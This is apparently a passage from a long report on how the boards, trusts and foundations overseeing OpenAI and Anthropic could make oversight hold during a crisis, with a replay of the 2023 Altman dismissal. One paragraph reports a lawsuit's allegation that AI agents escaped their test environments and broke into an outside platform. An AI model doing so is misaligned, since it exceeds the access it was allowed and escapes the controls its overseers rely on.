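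Anthropic's trustees should have no financial stake, so a falling share price would not affect their own money or their budget for charitable work. Mowshowitz put the company's cash at about $131 billion before the flotation, which then raised about $117 billion more. Commitments due in the 12 months from the end of September total $70.7 billion, nearly all for computing. The combined $248 billion would cover commitments at that rate for about three and a half years, before counting wages or income. On that evidence, no investor could force the board to give in by withholding its next payment.

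The longer commitments look more dangerous because they total roughly $900 billion, and the cash covers little more than a quarter of that. Anthropic earned $16.8 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $67 billion a year at that pace, slightly less than the computing bill for the coming year. It is committed to buying the chips whether or not it releases the models that would pay for them. A trust that wanted to hold back a major model would therefore be proposing to cut income without cutting these costs, and the directors it had chosen would know this well.

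Anthropic depends on several suppliers. Google, NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom and Microsoft all sell it chips or computing power, directly or through partners, and all bought shares in a private sale alongside the flotation. If one turned hostile, the others could make up part of the shortfall over time. But their interests overlap, because each gains when Anthropic grows and buys more equipment. Zinner describes contracts that let suppliers decide when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it does not pay rent. He adds that these rights do not prove that anyone has used them to apply pressure.

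Legal scholar Lévesque's *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three resolve such tensions in favour of financial interest, whatever their legal form. The size of Anthropic's commitments supports her. But earlier in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, and lost all its federal business for a time. A company that always put financial interest first is unlikely to have done that, unless it expected the refusal to attract more customers and staff than it lost. On the public evidence, Anthropic's executives deserve the credit, since nothing suggests that the trust made the decision. Her conclusion is therefore safer as a claim about the companies' governance structures than about every choice they make.

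### A threat by the staff to leave

OpenAI's memorandum binds the company and its foundation but not the employees. If the foundation tried to remove Altman again, the staff could threaten to leave again, and other AI companies would still be eager to hire them. The 2025 changes mainly help by giving the directors a less drastic option, such as delaying a model. Employees loyal to their chief executive may accept a delay, especially if Kolter can give them a technical reason for it. The old board, by contrast, had to defend its judgement of Altman's honesty, and its members felt unable to show their evidence.

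The same thinking applies at Anthropic, except that the trustees cannot order a delay themselves. If they thought Dario Amodei was misleading the board, their four directors could outvote the other three and dismiss him, and the founders could not remove those four through the general vote. That would make them safer than Allegro's directors, one of whom Klaassen unseated. But Amodei would still be a co-founder, and with the support of three of the other six co-founders he could direct the founders' share. If Mowshowitz is right about the override, Amodei and his allies would then need only the employees' support to use it.

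The outcome would depend on what the staff believed within a day or two. Amodei and the other founders speak to them regularly, while most employees have probably never met a trustee. Like Altman, the founders would benefit from being the people through whom the directors, investors and staff know one another. But a formal vote would probably take longer than collecting names in a shared document over a weekend, and the trustees could use that time to explain themselves.

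Going public changes employees' incentives in two directions. In 2023, OpenAI's staff were waiting for a share sale that depended on Altman's return. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* observed that an IPO could let some of Anthropic's employees sell stock they had earned. Once they can sell on an exchange, nobody can win their support by holding up a single large payout. But they can also see how the share price responds to a dismissal. If the stock fell 20% the next morning, someone with $5 million in shares would lose $1 million on paper. An employee who has already sold has less to lose by walking out.

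### Choosing the replacements

If OpenAI's foundation removed the company's board, the foundation's directors would choose a new one, and investors would have no right to nominate its members. The foundation's own board is more vulnerable because, as in 2023, nobody outside the nonprofit elects its directors, and they can fill vacancies with people like themselves. If a crisis drove out several directors, the few who remained would again choose the replacements, perhaps while Altman and the investors exchanged candidates' names by text.

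The attorney general is the main new safeguard, because he has OpenAI's commitments in writing and could go to court if the company broke them. If the 2023 settlement had included such a document, the company could not have dropped parts of the settlement as easily. But the attorney general does not choose directors, and a new board could keep every written promise while appointing a committee that never halted anything.

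At Anthropic, three votes are enough to appoint a trustee, whether four or all five seats are filled. Trustees serve one-year terms, so each needs the others' continued support to stay on. This may help the trust remove a member who neglects the work, but it could equally discourage a trustee from opposing the majority. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the founders helped select the first trustees, which could protect the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called choosing five people for such a job "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

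The founders have kept a smaller role in choosing trustees. Because the trust controls most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and does not require its nominating committee to be independent. Anthropic used this exemption to put co-founder Daniela Amodei on the committee, which also receives notice of new trustees. The notice does not let her veto a candidate, but it gives her time to object privately before the trustees vote.

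The trust's membership has also changed quickly. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined, but he was not among the four trustees in October. Bernanke had joined in June and Stubbs in October, so half of the trustees had served for less than six months when Anthropic went public. New members may bring independence, but they need time to learn whom to believe. In a crisis, they would be choosing between executives they had known for a few months and directors their predecessors had appointed.

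If the founders leave and their special share lapses, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups with three-year terms, KSL reports. Public investors would then gain real influence over the seats the trust does not fill, but they could contest only about a third of the board each year. The trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, so the trustees may matter far more in ten years than they do now.

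### Powers used so far

The trust appointed Narasimhan to the board in April 2026, and Liddell and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, hold two of its other seats. It lost its majority in May, when Jay Kreps resigned from its fourth seat. The trust had still not filled that seat in early October, which left its directors with three of the six occupied seats.

If all six directors had attended a meeting, the trust's three could not have dismissed Dario Amodei, since three of six is not a majority. On most other questions the charter let the chief executive break a tie, so a split between the trust's directors and the rest would have gone his way. This period included the June dispute in which the government forced Fable 5 offline, and much of the preparation for the flotation. The trust lacked a majority only because its trustees had not filled a seat.

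There is no public case of the trust removing a director, blocking a decision or opposing the founders. Nor is there one of OpenAI's safety committee halting a release, or of the foundation using its right to remove the company's board. That may be because the companies have behaved well, because the overseers settled their objections in private, or because they wanted to avoid conflict. The public record would look much the same in each case. The founders' 50.1% is also untested, because it dates only from November.

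An appointment that everyone welcomes is weak evidence that a body could push through a contested one. OpenAI's old board appointed several directors without trouble before it dismissed Altman. Of all these rights, the committee's power to halt a release would be the easiest to test without risking the company. If the committee delayed one model for a month and Altman complied, staff and investors would learn that such an order can take effect, and the committee would learn how much resistance to expect to the next one.

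### Companies that a founder or parent controls

Other large AI developers have nothing like OpenAI's foundation or Anthropic's trust. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through supervoting shares. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which now owns his AI company, xAI. Google, whose founders also hold supervoting shares, owns DeepMind outright and turned down its request for independence. An internal safety body at these companies can advise the person or parent company in charge, but it cannot choose the directors who might overrule them.

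Founder control has also become common among newly listed companies. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's founders' share is therefore a fairly ordinary arrangement in an unusual form, and the trust is the experimental part of the company's governance.

A controlling founder would pass some of the four tests easily. Zuckerberg can find out almost anything about Meta, and nobody else chooses his replacement. His decisions are likely to hold unless outsiders can cut off something he badly needs, as they did to Adam Neumann at WeWork. But he would have the same control if he decided to release a model over his own safety team's objections. OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust exist to make such a decision reversible, but to reverse it, either one would have to overrule people who know the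 company better than it does.

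## Measures that could help oversight hold under pressure

OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman on a Friday, and by Monday nearly all the staff had threatened to leave. Measures to protect such a decision have to work within about 72 hours, so a board cannot wait until after the vote to look for a successor or start a lawsuit. Directors can put most of the useful measures in place through routine preparation before a crisis.

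### Directors with their own sources

A board that learns about the company mainly from its chief executive can set up other sources of information. It can hire a lawyer who works only for the outside directors, give those directors two or three staff, and change the bylaws so that directors may question any employee and read any document. Employees also need a protected way to reach the outside directors without going through their managers.

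In the first 72 hours of a crisis, the lawyer would mostly use work she had already done. She would have a file of checked documents and would know which witnesses had agreed to let the directors name them. Practising lawyers writing in LegalTech News suspected that OpenAI's board had taken little or no outside advice, and pointed out that Delaware courts look favourably on directors who take it. The board did have lawyers, but their known advice was to say little, which helped protect the directors from a lawsuit more than from a revolt.

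A chief executive may tell directors less if they have their own informants, as Adams and Ferreira's theory of friendly boards predicts. Informants also cannot report what nobody in the company knows. In November 2026 four nonprofits sued five AI companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that hundreds of AI agents escaped their test environments at OpenAI that July and broke into an outside online platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. If so, even a director with perfect access to the staff could not have learned of the incident from them during those days.

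Law professors Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, propose that state company law require AI start-ups to have a safety committee of three independent directors, all AI safety experts. The committee, modeled on the audit committees of listed companies, would recommend safety rules to the full board and require periodic audits.

Such a committee might have discovered the missing GPT-4 approvals sooner, but it would have been little use once the revolt began. It could only make recommendations to the board, and its members would have faced the same staff letter as the three outside directors OpenAI already had in 2023. Appointing members is also a problem. Because people in venture capital all know of one another, Fan and Nguyen suggest listing candidates on the website of the National Venture Capital Association. That would leave the list with the investors'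 own trade body, although committee members may have to resist investors.

*Sam Altman, OpenAI, and The Importance of Corporate Governance* (Trautman and Foster, 2025) stresses professional, experienced governance, and Sutskever also blamed the haste of OpenAI's board on its inexperience. But Hewlett-Packard's directors had plenty of experience and still chose a chief executive who lasted 11 months. People who have sat on many boards are also more likely to know the executives and investors they may have to oppose. A board can get much of the benefit of experience by hiring experienced advisers without giving them a vote.

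### A successor who has already agreed

Large companies commonly keep an emergency plan that names who would take over if the chief executive died or fell ill. A board can review the plan every year without arousing suspicion, and can brief the named successor on the company's cash, contracts and main risks. If the board then dismissed the chief executive on a Friday, the successor could speak to the staff that afternoon and spend the weekend asking each senior manager whether they intended to stay.

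However, an executive who agrees to stand in for a sick colleague may not be willing to replace a sacked one. Murati might well have promised to cover an illness, but the directors could not have asked her about a dismissal without revealing their plan. A board could avoid this problem by naming a director as the stand-in, as Allegro's did, or by paying a retired executive a yearly fee to be available. But the staff may not follow an outsider. Shear's appointment did nothing to slow the revolt at OpenAI, and Market Basket's employees refused to work for two replacements in 2014.

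### Cash, contracts and unusual debt

A cash reserve would let directors take a threat to withhold funds less seriously. A company that spends $400 million a month more than it earns needs $2.4 billion to last six months without its investors. The directors would not spend this money during the crisis, since no supplier is likely to switch off the computers in the first three days. Contracts can help in the same way. A supplier could promise to provide computing power at the agreed price for a year after any change of chief executive, and an investor could promise not to delay its payments because of such a change.

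These promises would not have stopped Microsoft from offering jobs to OpenAI's staff. To do that, the directors would have needed a clause that barred Microsoft from hiring OpenAI employees in large numbers for some months after a dismissal. Such a clause would be legally awkward because California law restricts agreements that limit where people can work, and American antitrust officials have prosecuted companies for agreeing not to hire each other's employees. It would also take away the staff's best protection against a bad board.

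Reserves are also expensive, because an AI company that keeps $2.4 billion in the bank cannot spend that money on chips, while its rivals can spend theirs.

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for companies' tendency to abandon their social aims under market pressure. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2025) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against ordinary shareholders but gave large stakes to "superstakeholders", indispensable employees and suppliers who want profit. One remedy is to raise money through unusual debt and pay these people in cash instead of shares. With one type of debt, lenders accept a low interest rate, and the debt turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission.

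Suppose a company has 100 million shares, and its debt would convert into another 25 million if the directors dropped the mission. The existing holders would then own 80% of the company. An employee with $5 million in shares would lose about $1 million, less her part of what the company saved by not repaying the debt. She might therefore hesitate to press the directors to drop the mission.

That would work over a weekend only if everyone already agreed on what counted as abandoning the mission. At OpenAI, both the directors and the staff said they were defending the mission. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* also acknowledges that few investors may want to buy such debt.

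### Share sales that do not depend on one person

A private company can let its employees sell shares every quarter instead of arranging one large sale every year or two. In the earlier example, an employee hoped to sell $1 million of OpenAI shares, and Altman's return was worth $600,000 to her. If only a quarterly sale of $250,000 had been pending, his return would have been worth $150,000. OpenAI has since moved towards more frequent sales.

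After a dismissal, the company could tell staff within hours that the next share sale would go ahead on its usual date, but it could not promise the price. During the crisis, outside investors reportedly considered valuing OpenAI's shares at zero. Buyers would ask for a large discount before committing to a price that held whatever happened.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* also considers share awards that grow or shrink over about three years, depending on how well the company meets its safety goals. These might change how people work, but they would do little to calm a revolt. Someone whose award could shrink by 20% for poor safety, but whose shares might become worthless without Altman, would still want him back. A three-year award also cannot reflect a danger that becomes visible only after ten years. Safety is hard to measure, too, and whoever measures it has great influence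 over pay, so the article favours an outside referee similar to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

### Prepared reasons and an outside appointing panel

Before they vote, directors can draft two explanations and have a defamation lawyer check both. A short public statement would name the successor and give one or two documented examples. A longer private version would go to the main investor, the suppliers and the senior staff within an hour. The dismissal at OpenAI drew wide attention even though the board released its brief statement on a Friday, a common way to bury news. LegalTech News points out that it was a slow news day before a holiday week.

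A detailed accusation is hard to withdraw, which makes a quiet settlement less likely. It also gives the chief executive, who may know the facts better than the directors, something specific to rebut. Apple's board won in 1985 with almost no explanation. A board most needs to prepare its reasons when it depends on outsiders' patience.

Directors under pressure can also bargain away their seats. A company's rules could let a three-person outside panel, perhaps including a retired judge, fill any seat that falls vacant within six months of a chief executive's dismissal. Under such a rule at OpenAI, Altman, Microsoft and the old directors could have suggested names, but only in writing and with reasons. If the panel kept a list of vetted candidates, it could appoint temporary directors within 72 hours.

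Someone would still have to choose the panel, and people eminent enough to serve on it would probably know some of the executives and investors. They would also know little about the company. The panel would mainly stop the side that prevailed in the crisis from choosing who investigates it.

### Attorneys general, auditors and Congress

When a charity controls an AI company, as the OpenAI Foundation does, state attorneys general can enforce the charity's purpose. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, cited this power in arguing that the nonprofit should keep control. Without that control, the letter warned, only shareholders could sue over the balance between profit and mission, and most of them would want more profit. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI must remain accountable to the public and its charitable purpose*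 proposed that the attorneys general or an independent commission of AI experts enforce the mission, and warned that a nonprofit without control could not carry out orders from the attorneys general. The 2025 settlement kept the foundation in control, which removes much of that worry.

An attorney general can ask a judge for an emergency order within days, but must know what is happening and have legal grounds to act. A chief executive who misleads the board has not necessarily broken charity law. The directors could agree in advance to notify the attorney general if they dismiss the chief executive, so that the attorney general's staff hear their account first. Executives and investors can also lobby an elected attorney general, although a court order leaves a public record.

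Outside auditors could help faster in a crisis if they had already completed their audits. An auditor who had examined the GPT-4 approvals could have quickly told Nadella whether Toner was right about them. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026. They also aim to have an independent board committee meet by January 31, 2027 to review whether they are keeping their commitments.

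But the pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can also replace one who is too critical. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They wanted mandatory, independent audits.

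The companies agreed on these dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that a few executives and officials are making such decisions in private, without political accountability. The task force can press a company within days, but its members already listen to the people they would be pressing.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three major proposals before Congress, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before each release, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would leave testing to independent organisations. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. Under that draft,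 the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. A separate bill, described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain emergencies.

The three main proposals deal with models and would not decide who runs a company. They could still help a board by lowering the stakes of a dispute with its chief executive. If the government can halt a dangerous model, the model could still be stopped even if the directors lose. The Commerce Department acted within a day of Amazon's warning about Fable 5, so the government can move quickly. But that case also shows that companies have access to the officials who would hold these powers.

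They can also reach Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, describes a draft that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers, which he considers much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Congress is also slow. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor.

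Lévesque's report for the AI Now Institute, a research group, ends with ways for outsiders to hold companies to their missions. Her summary, *Coming Soon*, highlights shareholder activism and the stricter duties that securities law places on listed companies. Those duties have already produced figures that trustees and outsiders can use to judge how long a company could withstand pressure. Anthropic's November filing, which Lévesque cites, showed an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Shareholder campaigns take months, however, and a falling share price can frighten directors within minutes of a dismissal.

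The law professor Zephyr Teachout prefers a more drastic remedy, which is to dissolve companies that repeatedly break the law. In an interview with Marcus (2026), *Can companies like OpenAI keep getting away with what they are doing?*, she calls this power the strongest tool available. It might deter executives over several years, but it would not help directors in the middle of a revolt, because dissolving the company would take far too long and would destroy what most of them were trying to save.

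### The case against protecting boards

Any measure that helps a board's good decisions hold under pressure will also protect bad ones that pressure could have corrected. Suppose 100 boards dismiss their chief executives, 70 of them rightly, and pressure reverses 60% of the dismissals, whether right or wrong. That reverses 42 good decisions and 18 bad ones. If new protections cut the reversal rate to 20%, pressure reverses only 14 good decisions and six bad ones. The protections have therefore saved 28 good decisions and preserved 12 bad ones.

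That trade-off is worthwhile unless an uncorrected mistake does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as the loss of a good decision. If the boards were right only half the time, the protections would save 20 good decisions and preserve 20 bad ones. Boards should therefore start with the measures that improve their judgement, such as their own lawyer and protected channels for staff. Measures that mainly help directors resist pressure can come later.

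Those later measures could also entrench poor directors. LegalTech News complained that nobody on OpenAI's board represented investors, and doubted that the law let directors put humanity's interests entirely ahead of those of investors and employees. One compromise is to protect a dismissal for a limited time, perhaps 60 days, while someone independent reviews it. Directors would still have to explain their decision, but not while employees were threatening to leave within days. Market Basket's directors accepted a similar risk when they asked a court to rule on a dismissal they had made.

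Investors may also refuse to fund a company whose overseers nobody can remove. OpenAI raised only $130.5 million in donations, and *Not for Private Gain* quotes Altman saying in 2023 that it had "tried and failed enough" to raise the money it needed as a nonprofit. Yet Microsoft committed billions without a voting seat on the board, and investors bought Anthropic's shares although the trust can choose most of its directors. The letter cites reports that investors in OpenAI made their money conditional on removing the cap on profits, a demand about earnings rather than control. So investors seem willing to accept weak control of a company they expect to make them very rich, but a less promising start-up would have more trouble raising money on those terms.

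### The OpenAI weekend with three measures in place

Suppose that by the autumn of 2023, OpenAI's outside directors had their own lawyer, who had checked the evidence and cleared a statement. Suppose they also had a retired executive who had agreed, under a routine emergency plan, to run the company at short notice, and had arranged for employees to be able to sell shares every quarter. Assume everyone else starts in the same position as they did that November.

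The lawyer goes through Sutskever's memo and the directors' own complaints. She sets aside the third-hand story about Y Combinator and anything that would expose Murati as a source. That leaves two useful complaints, one about the missing GPT-4 approvals and the other about Microsoft's unapproved test of the model in India.

In this scenario, the directors dismiss Altman on Friday, publish the example of the GPT-4 approvals and introduce his replacement to the staff. Murati keeps her old job and does not have to lead the company or defend the board. Toner phones Nadella with both examples, which are more specific than "jealousies". One of the complaints is about Microsoft's own conduct, however, and hearing it may not make him more sympathetic.

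Brockman and the three senior researchers still resign that night, and Conway still calls the dismissal a coup. But reporters now have a specific question for Altman. If he has a good answer, perhaps that he misunderstood what the committee had approved, the directors will look hasty. On Saturday the company confirms that the next share sale will go ahead, although nobody can say at what price. The new chief executive spends the day calling senior managers, most of whom have worked with Altman for years and have never met his replacement.

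With the three measures in place, Nadella still has to decide on Sunday night whether to offer the staff jobs. None of the measures removes his fear of losing them to a competitor. If he makes the offer, employees can again threaten to leave with little risk to themselves. Fewer may sign the letter this time, because the company has a leader, less of their money depends on Altman, and some believe the accusation. Sutskever might also stay on the board's side if he no longer expects the company to collapse.

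In the earlier example of a board weighing a dismissal, the directors should hold firm if they think a walkout is less than 30% likely. The outside job offer had raised their estimate to 60%, so the three measures would have to cut it by at least half. That is possible but far from certain. Market Basket's directors prevented a walkout in 2025, but the majority shareholders supported them and no rival was offering jobs to the whole staff.

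The preparations might also have failed before Friday. If the lawyer and the retired executive had both known the real plan, and each had a 10% chance of alerting Altman, there would have been a 19% chance that at least one of them did. Checking the evidence would have taken weeks, and the majority against Altman might not have lasted that long. Even with enough time, the directors could not have stopped Microsoft from hiring their staff without a contract that forbade it, and OpenAI would have had to ask for that clause while asking Microsoft for billions of dollars.
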